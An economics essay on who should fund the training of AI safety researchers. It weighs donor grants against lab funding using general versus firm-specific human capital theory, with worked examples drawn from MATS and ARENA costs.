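# Who Should Pay to Train AI Safety Researchers: General and Firm-Specific Human Capital

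## Who pays for AI safety training, and two arguments about who should

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its technical side includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), evaluations (testing a model for dangerous abilities) and control (limiting the damage a model could do even if its aims were bad). Its governance side covers regulation, standards and international agreements. Over the past five years or so, courses, bootcamps and fellowships have appeared to train people for this work, and philanthropic donors pay for most of them. Many graduates then take jobs at companies that could easily afford to train them.

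Labour economists typically predict who will pay for a worker's training by separating general training, which raises productivity equally at many employers, from firm-specific training, which raises it only at the employer that provides it. In AI safety, donors may be filling a gap that employers leave, or they may be paying for training that employers would have funded anyway.

### The employers

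*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. They work mainly for frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable AI models), nonprofits and governments. The frontier labs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, which is known for its work on control, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and GovAI, which studies governance. Britain runs an AI Security Institute and the United States a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A few startups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, also hire safety researchers.

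AI firms can offer some staff millions of dollars, as 80,000 Hours notes, but organisations devoted to safety cannot match that.

### The training

A would-be researcher often goes through several programmes before getting a first job. In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which both run such programmes, described the usual route as, in order, an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, the ARENA bootcamp, SPAR (Kairos's remote mentorship scheme), a MATS fellowship and a junior research post.

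BlueDot, which started in 2021, introduces newcomers to AI safety and helps them look for work in the field. According to 80,000 Hours' guide, it has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now hold full-time safety jobs. But the same guide puts the whole field at a little over a thousand people, which would mean that almost everyone in it took a BlueDot course. More likely, the two figures use different definitions of a safety job, or the field has grown since 2025. With seven staff for thousands of students, BlueDot must spend far less on each student than a fellowship does.

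The next step is ARENA, a bootcamp that gives participants a few weeks of intensive practice in machine-learning engineering, which most technical safety jobs require. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, calls both ARENA and MATS "second-stage" programmes, where the field can set a high bar for entry even if the introductory courses attract a broad range of people.

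MATS costs much more per head. Stanford students started it as a side project, and it is now a nonprofit that runs research fellowships in Berkeley and London. The fellowships are full-time, paid and mentored, and last several months, but they are not jobs. The mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood, so lab employees already do some of the teaching, whether on company time or their own. For autumn 2026, MATS moved to three cohorts a year and offered fellows $5,000 a month. It has announced a monthly stipend of $6,400 for winter 2027. Fellows in both cohorts also get a budget for compute, the rented processing power they use to run experiments.

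| | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stipend per month | $5,000 | $6,400 |
| Compute per month | $8,000 | up to $8,000 (non-technical) or $16,000 (technical) |
| Other support | housing, meals, travel | housing, meals, travel |
| Stipend for the whole programme (rough arithmetic) | $11,500 | $17,700 |
| Compute for the whole programme, at most (rough arithmetic) | $18,400 | $22,100 or $44,200 |

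Stipend and compute for a technical fellow in the winter cohort could therefore cost about $62,000, roughly double the autumn figure of $30,000. That excludes housing, food, flights and MATS's own staff. It probably also understates the cost of a typical fellow because, as Kidd wrote in the discussion under his post, MATS had accepted three-quarters of one recent cohort into a six-month extension.

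Places in training programs are scarce. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of all applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. Kidd also described a SPAR batch of about 300 people as three times the size of MATS, which implies that a MATS cohort had roughly 100 fellows at the time.

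### The scale, and the main funder

Kairos and Constellation expect some twenty research programmes to train between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in programmes for people who will not become researchers. The projection rests on a mix of public and private information and on extrapolation from data that end in late 2024. It counts fellows loosely, including participants in SPAR, which pays no stipend and accepts part-timers, as well as those in MATS. One of the programmes, the Anthropic Fellows Program, belongs to a frontier lab. Some people may well be counted twice because they move from one programme to the next. Still, Kairos and Constellation put the number of researchers now in the field at only a few thousand, so the number trained in a year would be roughly comparable to the number already working in it.

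Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for more AI safety work than anyone else. Its capacity-building team, which tries to increase the number of people working on catastrophic risks, gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to a post by team member Asya Bergal defending its work. She says the team has eleven staff, a third of the organisation's grantmaking capacity on AI, and names MATS and BlueDot among the biggest grantees. The others include 80,000 Hours, Constellation, the London co-working space LISA, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. Because the money pays for careers advice, events, desks and university groups as well as research training, dividing the total by the number of fellows would not give the cost of training each one.

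Bergal's case for the spending starts from what people in the field call the multiplier argument. Someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of the friend's career, instead of doing safety research in that time, almost doubles what they achieve over a lifetime. This conclusion depends on how good the recruiter's own research would have been and on whether deliberate effort can change other people's careers. Bergal concentrates on the second question and argues that it can, using surveys and the career histories of people she considers influential. She grants that she has no rigorous method for comparing recruitment with direct research, and that some capacity-building does harm, for instance by giving influence to people who make the field worse.

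Her post also includes a short interview with Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood. He sees MATS and Redwood as two different philosophies for getting more technical safety research done. He thinks it is very unclear which is better, though MATS "looks at the very least competitive". Money that a donor spends on training can't pay for research directly, but Shlegeris does not think choosing training has obviously been a mistake.

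Under Bergal's argument, a grant succeeds if it moves someone into safety work, regardless of who else might have paid for the move. But if a company would have paid, the person's career would look the same as in her examples, and the grant would just have saved the company money. The next two arguments disagree about how often a company would have paid.

### The argument that donors fill a gap

In the terms of labour economics, the case for donor money has four premises.

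1. The skills are useful to many employers.
2. No single employer can recover the cost of teaching them.
3. Trainees cannot finance the training themselves.
4. The training is worth more to society than it costs.

Suppose Redwood paid for someone to spend three months learning to run experiments on language models. Anthropic, METR and the British institute could all use that person afterwards and offer a salary that reflected the new skill. Redwood would have to match the offer or lose the person, and it wouldn't get its money back either way. A manager at Redwood who foresaw this would not pay for the training, and a manager at Anthropic who expected Redwood to bid for its trainees would not pay either.

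The natural alternative is for trainees to pay, since they will earn the higher salary. But they would need savings or a loan to cover months without income in Berkeley or London, two expensive cities, and possibly a compute bill larger than their living costs, for a career that may not work out. SPAR's 300 places show that some people will give their time without a stipend, but SPAR is remote and lets them keep a job or degree. A full-time fellowship in another country requires them to move and leaves little time for either.

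If neither the employer nor the trainee pays, the training does not happen. This gives a donor a reason to pay only if the training is worth its cost. That is the fourth premise, and it has to hold for the next trainee as well as for the field as a whole. Some people in the field have doubts about it. Kairos and Constellation write that additional researchers now seem to bring smaller returns, especially outside the top tenth of research talent, and that posts for managers, organisers and founders are harder to fill. They were launching a residency for such people when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress it. But they also run research programmes, and the claim makes those programmes look less valuable.

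### The argument that donors replace company money

The opposing argument needs only three premises, all of them about the frontier labs.

1. Labs value these people at more than the training costs.
2. Labs can pay for such training, and they already pay for some.
3. Labs would pay for more of it if donors withdrew.

The first premise is plausible because a winter fellowship at MATS costs perhaps $62,000 plus board and overheads, which a company that pays some of its staff millions of dollars might regard as a modest recruitment expense. The obvious evidence for the second premise is the Anthropic Fellows Program.

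The third is a prediction, and the conclusion depends on it. The other two make it plausible but don't establish it. If donors stopped paying, each lab might wait for its rivals to train researchers, since a lab benefits most when someone else does the training. Or a lab might expand its own programme within a year because it could no longer recruit from MATS. How labs behave now, while donors are paying, is compatible with either outcome. If the prediction is right, donor grants leave the number of trained researchers about where it would have been anyway and mainly reduce training budgets at some of the richest companies in the world.

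The two arguments differ on whether an employer would find it worthwhile to pay for training, but they may apply to different people. A lab could be willing to train its own future staff while nobody trains those who will go to METR or to a government institute. Paying for a course that has reached 7,000 newcomers is also different from paying for a hundred places on a research fellowship. The same donor could therefore fund some training that nobody else would pay for and some that a company would otherwise have paid for itself.

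The gap argument requires showing that a whole set of private buyers, including trainees, would not pay for the training, while the substitution argument requires showing only that one kind of buyer would.

### The objection to MATS, and the reply

A version of the substitution argument appeared in the comments under Kidd's post. Kidd had argued that founders of organisations get too little status in AI safety, and that founders and training programmes are the main constraint on growing the field tenfold or a hundredfold in eight years. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he is such a founder.

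One commenter thought he had missed the best counter-argument. An ordinary startup learns from its customers whether it is any good, but a safety nonprofit has no such customers. It takes its cues from funders, the labs, and what confers prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. The labs largely determine what is prestigious because most of the best safety researchers already work for them. Anyone who wants to grow fast also needs money from Open Philanthropy, as the commenter still called it, and its dominant outlook was close to Anthropic's. So, the commenter argued, an organisation built for growth will tend to drift towards whatever the labs want or endorse.

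The commenter then applied this to MATS. A sceptic could say that MATS mostly recruits and trains machine-learning talent for the labs, and that scarce AI safety money shouldn't go to "make recruitment & training easier for extremely well resourced companies". The commenter did not quite adopt this view, and was more hopeful about organisations whose founders are closer to research.

Kidd welcomed the comment. He agreed that a field can fix too easily on a few prominent research agendas, especially where well-paid lab staff and nonprofit funders are close to each other. He said MATS deliberately picks some mentors for their diversity, puts people who disagree on the committee that selects them, requires staff to declare conflicts of interest, and encourages open reasoning. He expected the problem to shrink as MATS grew. His reply addresses the worry that the labs shape what MATS fellows think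 about, but not the question about money.

Elsewhere in the thread, Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni work on making AI more capable at frontier labs and another 22% do safety work at for-profit companies, which would leave most of them outside the firms the sceptic had in mind. He also remarked that Anthropic prefers talented people who share its mission, especially for its safety teams, and has a hard time finding them. Both sides can cite this difficulty. If such people are hard to find, they should be very valuable to Anthropic, which gives the company a motive to train more of them. But Anthropic has had both the motive and the money for some time, and by Kidd's account the shortage persists.

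Another participant pointed out that anyone who merely wanted the field to grow could go to work at Anthropic or DeepMind, which "can consume tons of talent", and added that the consequences would be quite bad. The objection here is that sending people to the labs does harm, and it would apply equally if the labs paid for all the training. The sceptic's substitution argument is only that the donor's money achieves little.

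How much it matters if a grant merely spares a lab some expense depends on what else the money could do. The sceptic's question assumed that AI safety is short of funds. A few months later, Kairos and Constellation wrote that "our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people", and that many expect the money available to grow significantly over the next two to three years. If they are right, such a grant is wasteful but does little harm, because few good projects lack funding. If money is as scarce as the sceptic assumed, every such grant leaves another safety project without funding.

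## General and firm-specific training in a competitive labour market

Since at least Arthur Pigou's *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), economists have worried that firms train too few workers because other firms can hire the workers away. According to *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999), a survey of theories of training, Pigou argued that firms don't have an efficient incentive to invest in workers' skills because workers can quit and take those skills to other employers. The benefit that the next employer gets from training it did not pay for is called a poaching externality. Early writers concluded that governments had to subsidise training. Pigou's argument applies to AI safety in the example of Redwood, which would not train someone whom Anthropic might then hire.

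In a later book, *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to society. In one of his examples, tenant farmers lose the benefit of their improvements when the lease ends, so they improve the land too little and may even run it down near the end of the lease. An employer who trains a worker is in much the same position, because the worker owns the skill and can leave with it. Pigou thought the gap between the two returns could close completely only if the landowner also made the investment, but he added that small farmers who owned their land would find it hard to raise the capital.

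The modern theory of training moves the investment to the owner in just this way, and runs into the same difficulty about capital.

### Who pays for general training

Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) distinguished general from firm-specific training. His examples of general training include a machinist who learns the trade in the army and can then work in a steel or aircraft firm, and a doctor who trains at one hospital and can practise at another. Much of what the military teaches astronauts and missile crews is close to firm-specific, and so is what any firm teaches new staff about how it works. Becker called training "specific" if it raises productivity more at the firm providing it than elsewhere, but his argument is easiest to follow at the two extremes, where training is either equally useful at other firms or useful only at the firm providing it.

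Suppose a worker with general training adds $230,000 a year to an employer's output and earns $210,000. A rival could offer $215,000 and still make $15,000 a year. Another could then offer $220,000, and the bidding would stop only when the worker's pay reached $230,000. In a competitive market, then, an employer has to pay a generally trained worker their full marginal product, the value they add to output, even if the employer paid for the training.

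Acemoglu and Pischke give a short derivation of who pays. A worker trains in one period, producing nothing, and works in the next. Let *t* be the amount of training, *f(t)* the worker's output afterwards, *c(t)* the cost of the training and *w(t)* the wage. Competition among employers makes *w(t)* = *f(t)*. If the firm pays for the training, its profit is

*f(t)* − *w(t)* − *c(t)* = −*c(t)*

The firm loses whatever it spends, so it spends nothing. If the worker pays, the worker ends up with

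*w(t)* − *c(t)* = *f(t)* − *c(t)*

This is also the total gain from training, because the firm breaks even. A worker who wants the highest income will therefore choose the amount of training that is best overall, where *f′(t)* = *c′(t)*. At that point, a little more training would add as much output as it cost. The derivation ignores interest and risk, and assumes that only the worker and the employer benefit from the work.

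When the employer provides the training, the worker can pay for it by accepting a lower wage. In Becker's notation, the wage during training is

*W₀* = *MP₀′* − *C*

where *MP₀′* is what the worker could have produced without stopping to train, and *C* is the full cost of training, including lost output as well as teachers and equipment. If *C* is larger than *MP₀′*, the wage is negative and the trainee pays a fee.

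Workers do sometimes pay for their own training. Acemoglu and Pischke mention apprentices in earlier centuries, who often paid fees or worked for very little until they had learned the trade. More recent cases include securities brokers, many with MBAs, who work for close to the minimum wage until they get their professional certification. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, described a youth who works almost without pay while learning a skilled trade, though he could earn more at first as an errand boy.

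Becker used this result to answer the poaching argument. Economists had compared training to an invention that the inventor can neither patent nor keep secret, so rivals copy it for free. Becker thought the comparison was misleading because nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it. The worker can charge every later employer for the skill, and so has a reason to pay for the training. Poaching hurts a firm only if the firm paid for the training.

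### A worked example

Suppose training costs $60,000, including any output lost while the worker learns, and raises the worker's output from $200,000 to $230,000 a year for the three years after the training year. If the skill is general, the outside wage (what the worker could earn at another employer) also rises to $230,000.

| General training | Firm pays | Worker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's pay in the training year | $200,000 | $140,000 |
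| Worker's pay in each of the next three years | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| Firm's gain or loss from training | −$60,000 | $0 |
| Worker's gain from training | $90,000 | $30,000 |

The total gain is $30,000 in both columns. The firm could try to recover its $60,000 by holding the worker's pay at $200,000 after the training, but the worker would leave and the firm would still lose $60,000. A worker who pays for the training gains $30,000, or about $14,600 at an interest rate of 10% a year, and breaks even at a rate of about 23%.

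Becker's best real example of an employer that pays for general training is the American military of the 1950s. It paid for much of the training of its pilots and mechanics, then paid them less than civilian employers would. A commercial firm that did both, he wrote, would have "the worst of both worlds", with too many trainees and too few trained staff. The military had little trouble attracting recruits to skilled jobs but great trouble keeping them. Well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

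The airlines were in roughly the same position as frontier labs today, since someone else trained many of the people they hired. But Becker did not ask what the airlines would have done without the military, so his example shows who benefited from the military's spending, not whether the airlines or the pilots would have paid for the training instead.

### Why firms and workers share the cost of firm-specific training

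Now suppose the same $60,000 buys training in a skill that only this employer can use, such as running experiments with its in-house software. Output still rises to $230,000, but the outside wage stays at $200,000.

If the firm pays the whole cost and keeps the wage at $200,000, it earns an extra $30,000 a year and has a net gain of $30,000 after three years. But the worker earns no more than another employer would pay, so has no particular reason to stay. If the worker quits after one year, the firm has a net loss of $30,000. If the worker instead pays the whole cost and earns $230,000 afterwards, the firm loses nothing by laying the worker off, and a layoff after one year leaves the worker with a net loss of $30,000.

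Becker worked out a solution in steps:

1. A firm that pays for the training can reduce quitting by offering more than the outside wage afterwards, which gives the worker part of the return.
2. The higher wage attracts more would-be trainees than the firm has places for.
3. The firm can bring the numbers back into line by asking trainees to bear part of the cost.

In the example, the two sides might split everything in half. The worker accepts $170,000 in the training year and earns $215,000 a year afterwards. Each side has put in $30,000 and gets back $15,000 a year, and each would lose by ending the job early. Becker wrote the general case as

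*W₀* = *MP₀′* − (1 − *a*)*C*

where *a* is the share of the return that the firm collects. (He assumed here that competition has brought the total return down to the cost, which is not so in the example.) With general training, *a* is zero and the worker pays for everything. The more firm-specific the training is, the more of it the firm will pay for.

Most training is partly general and partly firm-specific, and Becker treated it as the sum of the two. He expected trainees to also pay for most training that is useful throughout one industry or country, such as carpentry or French law, because a single firm could not easily collect the return. He noted, however, that firms sometimes jointly pay for apprenticeships.

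### What has to go wrong

In the worked example, the firm refuses to pay for general training, but the worker pays and the training takes place without a subsidy. A firm's refusal to pay is therefore not a sign of market failure, which people who cite the poaching argument often miss.

The argument that donors fill a gap in AI safety training therefore depends on its third premise, that trainees cannot pay. Without it, the second premise, that no single employer can recover the cost, gives donors little reason to pay. The public value of safety work is a separate reason for a subsidy. Many firms do pay for general training, which Acemoglu and Pischke explain by labour markets that are less competitive than Becker assumed, but this weakens the case for a donor. At least three things could stop trainees from paying.

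**Workers may lack credit.** As Becker pointed out, people cannot sell a skill outright or offer it as good collateral for a loan. They could take a wage cut to pay for training, but Acemoglu and Pischke note that people want to keep their spending steady, and they cannot do that during a large temporary cut without savings or a loan. Acemoglu and Pischke doubt that lenders will make these loans, because borrowers know more about their own prospects than lenders do and may work less hard once they have the money. In the worked example, someone who can borrow at 10% should take the training, but someone who can borrow only on a credit card at 25% should turn it down, even though the training is worth more than it costs.

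Becker was not sure that this problem was special to training. He thought a lender would also turn down an eighteen-year-old who wanted to borrow for machinery to start a firm. But he saw that the young entrepreneur can wait a few years and build up savings and a reputation, while a trainee loses more by waiting. A would-be safety researcher could work in software for five years first and save, but would think that a very bad plan if they expected the most dangerous AI systems to arrive within those five years.

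An employer could act as a lender by paying for training now and taking the money back from wages later, but only if it could stop the worker from leaving. Becker observed that a binding long-term contract would in effect make all training firm-specific, but that American courts had tended to treat such contracts as involuntary servitude. Even an enforceable contract could fix a worker's hours but not the quality of the work, and an unhappy worker could perform badly until the employer gave in. A trainee's lack of money therefore doesn't give a competitive employer a reason to pay, because the employer still would not get its money back.

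**Researchers may not trust the employer to train them.** Suppose a lab offers a junior researcher $140,000 instead of $200,000 and promises $60,000 worth of mentoring in return. Once the researcher has signed, the lab can save $40,000 by providing only $20,000 worth and filling the rest of the week with routine work. The researcher would struggle to prove in court how much a senior colleague had taught them. A sensible applicant would foresee this and refuse the pay cut, so the training would not happen even if the applicant had plenty of savings.

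Outside checks can help enforce a promise to train. In Germany, according to Acemoglu and Pischke, apprentices follow a set curriculum and take an external exam, while works councils monitor the training. A separate school can also help, because it has no other work to give its students and depends on its reputation for teaching. Becker noticed that people tend to learn a new industrial skill on the job at first, and schools take over some of the teaching as demand grows, as happened in engineering. MATS looks like an early case of this in AI safety. The difficulty of enforcing a promise may therefore explain why labs don't offer low-paid apprenticeships and why a separate fellowship is useful. It doesn't explain why a donor has to pay for the fellowship, since a school with a good reputation could charge fees.

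**They may not know whether they have the aptitude.** Becker thought that young people are especially unsure of their ability, and that the return on training takes so long to arrive that conditions may change in the meantime. Suppose the training in the worked example pays off for only 80% of trainees. On average it still returns $72,000 on a cost of $60,000. But each trainee faces a one-in-five chance of losing the whole $60,000, so a cautious person may decline. A donor who funds a hundred people can expect about eighty to succeed and needn't worry much about which ones. If the chance of success falls below two-thirds, however, the training loses money on average, and applicants are right to stay away.

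Uncertainty can also draw too many people into a field. Becker cited Adam Smith and Marshall, who thought that young people overrate their chances when choosing a profession, though he was not convinced that age was the explanation. In a field whose members believe they may be helping to prevent a catastrophe, an excess of applicants seems at least as likely as a shortage.

### What a fellow already pays

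Many fellows already pay for their training through the salary they give up, so the premise that trainees cannot pay is partly wrong. Becker insisted on counting lost earnings in the same way as fees. Someone who could earn $1,000 but gives up $800 for training has $200 left to live on, whether the $800 was tuition or lost pay.

MATS's winter 2027 stipend of about $17,700 is equivalent to $76,800 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier lab pays a new safety researcher $300,000 a year, or $69,200 over twelve weeks. A fellow who could have started at the lab straight away would contribute about $51,500 in forgone pay by taking the fellowship instead.

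But someone a lab would already hire has less need for a fellowship. For most fellows, lab pay is what they hope to earn after training, whereas *MP₀′* in Becker's equation is what a person could produce before it. The right comparison is therefore with the job the fellow would otherwise do during those twelve weeks, and the pay for that job varies a great deal between fellows. The table uses three assumed salaries, and the full cost is the fellow's lost pay plus the largest compute budget for a technical fellow, about $44,200.

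| Salary the fellow gives up | Pay lost over 12 weeks | Fellow's contribution after the stipend | Lost pay plus compute | Fellow's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $13,800 | none (gains $3,900) | $58,000 | none |
| $150,000 | $34,600 | $16,900 | $78,800 | 21% |
| $300,000 | $69,200 | $51,500 | $113,400 | 45% |

These figures are before tax. They exclude MATS's staff costs, and they also exclude the housing and meals it provides, which reduce what a fellow gives up. Even so, a recent graduate who would otherwise earn $60,000 gives up nothing, while a software engineer on $150,000 bears about a fifth of the cost. If the six-month extension that many MATS fellows receive paid the same stipend, the engineer would give up around $53,500 over the whole period of almost nine months.

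An engineer with several years of savings might be able to pay for the rest as well. Without a donor, a technical fellow who used the full compute budget would need $44,200, plus rent and food for three months. If the fellowship then led to a lab job at $300,000, the rise in pay would cover the engineer's full cost of $78,800 in a little over six months. The training may not account for the whole rise, because a person good enough to get into MATS might have reached the lab by another route. Still, the calculation suggests that lack of money is a weak reason to subsidise a well-paid engineer on the way to a frontier lab.

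The number of applicants partly supports the same conclusion. Becker predicted that many people will seek training if somebody else pays for it, and MATS turns away the great majority of its applicants. It could probably offer a smaller stipend and still fill every place, but with different people. Becker expected that where borrowing is hard, families would pay for training themselves, so richer families would buy more of it. Marshall likewise thought that parents were the only people likely to invest much in a young person's abilities. A fellowship without a stipend would favour applicants with savings or well-off parents, neither of which has much to do with talent for research.

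Some people cannot take the present offer. Someone with student debt has to keep up the payments during the fellowship, and someone with children or elderly parents may need more than $6,400 a month and may be unable to move to Berkeley. A foreigner whose right to live in the United States depends on a job there could lose that right by leaving the job for a fellowship. A larger stipend would help with debts and childcare, but not with the visa. The acceptance rate excludes anyone who never applied, so a large number of applicants is poor evidence that the stipend is high enough for everyone who would make a good researcher.

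### Loans or grants

If lack of credit is the only problem, a donor should lend. Acemoglu and Pischke conclude from Becker's theory that when workers cannot borrow, improving loan markets may be a better remedy than subsidising training directly. A trainee who expects to gain will take the loan and repay it, and the donor can then lend the same money to someone else. A grant uses that money to train people who would willingly have paid for the training themselves if they could borrow.

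An ordinary loan would push AI safety graduates towards the employers who pay most. The stipend and compute for a technical fellow in the winter cohort come to about $62,000. Repaying that over five years at 5% interest would cost about $14,000 a year, which is less than 5% of a $300,000 lab salary but 14% of a $100,000 nonprofit salary. The debt would therefore make hiring even harder for the safety nonprofits that a donor may want to staff. A fixed loan also does little to protect people against the risk of finding that they are no good at research, since they would owe the same amount.

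A loan whose repayments depend on income would avoid most of this. Graduates who joined a lab would repay in full, while those who went to METR or a government institute, or who left the field, would repay little or nothing. Commercial lenders dislike such loans because they attract people who expect to earn little. A donor might not mind, since many of those people in this field plan to work for nonprofits. Collecting repayments would still be troublesome, especially from graduates who move abroad, and some good applicants with debts or dependants would refuse any further obligation.

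The savings might also be small. Kidd counted about 24% of MATS alumni as working at companies. If that share of a cohort of 100 technical fellows each repaid $62,000 and nobody else repaid anything, the cohort would return about $1.5 million of the $6.2 million spent on it, before collection costs.

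## What a safety fellowship gives its trainees, and which employers can use it

The argument that donors should pay for AI safety training assumes that many employers can use what the programmes teach. The easiest way to check this is to look at a syllabus.

### Sorting the skills by employer

ARENA's autumn 2026 course brings about 30 people to London for four or five weeks. It pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. An optional first week teaches the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, a library for building them. Participants then build a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, and learn to interpret language models, for instance with linear probes (simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity encodes a given fact). The next two weeks cover reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) and evaluations. Participants spend the last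 week on a research project.

The syllabus lists 25 topics before the project week. By a rough count, an ordinary company that trains or adapts language models could use 16 of them: the basics, building and running GPT-style models, all of reinforcement learning, and how to construct benchmarks, testing pipelines and agents. The other nine, which include interpretability techniques and AI control, matter mainly to safety teams. The course looks more specialised when measured by exercises. The first four chapters of the online version have 28 sets of exercises, 12 of them in the interpretability chapter, according to Classmethod's engineering blog post *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026). In its report on the summer 2026 course, ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply equally to general AI development, so it favours applicants who seem likely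 to choose safety work.

A MATS project is harder to classify because each fellow does something different. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Kidd explains that fellows work on a question within a mentor's line of research, have to justify any compute they want, and hope to finish with a paper. Any employer that does AI research can use someone who has learned to design an experiment and notice when a result is wrong, but fewer can use the fellow's knowledge of the topic. If the mentor works at Anthropic, knowing how that mentor thinks is most useful to Anthropic. But fellows are not employees, and they seem to run their experiments on rented machines and through labs' commercial APIs, so they probably learn little about any lab's internal systems.

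| What the trainee learns | Where | Who can use it | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Most of ARENA | Almost any company that builds or adapts AI models | General |
| Experimental method | MATS projects, ARENA's last week | Labs, nonprofits, government institutes, universities, other companies' research teams | Mostly general |
| Safety topics, such as interpretability or control | Part of ARENA, most MATS projects | Perhaps a dozen employers | Transferable |
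| One mentor's approach to research | MATS | Mainly the mentor's employer | Close to firm-specific |
| A lab's internal models and tools | Hardly anywhere outside the lab | That lab | Firm-specific |

The premise therefore holds well for engineering and less well for safety topics, which are the reason the programmes exist.

### When only a few employers can use a skill

Becker thought it was hard to assess the effect of training that only a handful of firms could use, and guessed that it would resemble that of firm-specific training. Stevens (1994), in *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*, developed a separate theory of such training. She called a skill transferable if more than one employer can use it but competition among them is too weak to push the wage up to the worker's marginal product. Stevens (1999), in *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational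 Training?*, lists three possible causes of this weak competition, all of which plausibly apply to AI safety: few firms use the skill, firms need different versions of it, or workers and firms have trouble finding each other.

Groen (2005), in *Occupation-Specific Human Capital and Local Labor Markets*, sets out the 1994 model in two periods. One firm trains a worker in the first period, and *n* other firms could use the skill in the second. The worker's output after training is

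*m* + *a* + *ε₀* at the firm that did the training, and
*m* + *εᵢ* at outside firm *i*

where *m* is the transferable part of the training, *a* is the firm-specific part, and each *ε* is a random element that makes the worker a better match for some firms than for others. All the firms then bid. The worker joins the firm where their output is highest, at a wage equal to their second-highest output, because the winner only has to beat its closest rival.

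Suppose a nonprofit trains an interpretability researcher who would then add $230,000 a year to its own output, $245,000 to Lab A's or $260,000 to Lab B's. Lab B can hire the researcher for $245,000, the most Lab A would pay, and keep $15,000 a year even though it paid nothing for the training. Becker's answer to the poaching argument fails here because the researcher cannot get later employers to pay the full value of the skill. The nonprofit and the researcher together therefore have too little reason to invest in the training.

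The size of this leak depends on the number of bidders. The next table assumes that the worker's output at each employer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $260,000, and that none of the training is firm-specific.

| Employers that can use the skill, including the trainer | Average gap between the top two bids | Chance that an outside employer wins | Outside employers' expected gain per year |
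|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20,000 | 50% | $10,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | 67% | $10,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | 80% | $8,000 |
| 10 | $5,500 | 90% | $4,900 |
| 20 | $2,900 | 95% | $2,700 |

Stevens found that the problem of other firms benefiting from an employer's training is worst at "intermediate" levels of competition. With only one employer, no other firm can benefit, and with a great many, the gap between workers' pay and their productivity almost closes, as in Becker's competitive market. She concluded that firms train too few workers and teach too much firm-specific skill.

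With five employers, the outsiders would gain $24,000 over three years. A technical MATS fellow's stipend and compute may cost $62,000, so on these numbers the poaching externality would justify a partial subsidy at most. But the $60,000 range of outputs is invented, and the gain is proportional to it. With a range of $200,000, the outsiders would gain $80,000.

In the model, extra transferable training raises a worker's output equally at every firm, so it raises the second-highest bid, and therefore the wage, by the same amount. The worker gets the whole return from the extra training, and outside firms gain only from having one more trained person to bid for. If this is right, the market trains too few people but gives each of them enough training, so donors should fund more places before they fund longer fellowships.

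Stevens's own remedy was to make firms pay for more training than they would choose to provide. In her 1999 model, this requirement can fully correct the problem if weak competition is its only cause. A donor's grant also gets more people trained, but the other employers still benefit without paying.

Groen tested the 1994 model on 103 blue-collar occupations across American metropolitan areas. He chose blue-collar workers because they rarely move to another state. Where the local market for an occupation was larger, trained workers changed jobs more often and their training was more general. Market size mattered most in small markets. Safety researchers often move overseas for work, so their job market is global, but some specialities still have only a few employers worldwide.

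### When employers want different mixes of skills

Economists who teach firm-specific training tend to resort to trivial examples, such as knowing where the restrooms are. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, Lazear (2003) suggested that every skill might be general, but that each firm wants a different mix. His example was a small Silicon Valley start-up whose managers had to understand tax law, economics and the programming language Java. Many firms use each of these skills, but hardly any need all three in the same proportions, so a manager who left would probably not use everything they knew in their next job.

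With two skills, *A* and *B*, the worker's earnings at firm *i* are

*yᵢ* = *λᵢA* + (1 − *λᵢ*)*B*

where *λᵢ* is the weight that firm *i* puts on skill *A*. Suppose a researcher's software engineering (*A*) would be worth $200,000 to an employer that needed nothing else, and their research ability (*B*) would be worth $300,000. An interpretability team that puts a weight of 0.3 on engineering would pay $270,000. A control team that puts 0.7 on it would pay $230,000, so the researcher loses $40,000 by moving, even though both teams use both skills. If another interpretability team with a weight of 0.35 is hiring, the loss is only $5,000.

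Safety teams seem to want different mixes of skills. MATS (2026) analysed which applicants its mentors ranked for the summer 2026 fellowship and found that interpretability mentors favoured mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors favoured software engineering and soft skills. The mentors were choosing fellows rather than setting salaries, but many work for organisations that hire fellows. MATS also interviewed 31 team leaders and hiring managers about their needs. Kidd says organisations with 10 to 30 staff most want people who can manage a team and have research experience, a combination he compares to hitting two bullseyes.

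A worker who would lose $40,000 by leaving is easier to keep, so an employer can pay for some of the training and expect to recover the money. In the published version of his paper, Lazear (2009) concludes that the split of training costs depends on how many suitable employers there are, and that firms will pay for training that looks general. He expected the loss from moving to be largest in new industries with unusual combinations of skills, and AI safety could well be one. Poletaev and Robinson's *Human capital specificity* offers some support, using data on American workers who lost their jobs between 1984 and 2000. Their pay fell more predictably when they moved to a job with a different mix of skills than when they only changed industry or occupation.

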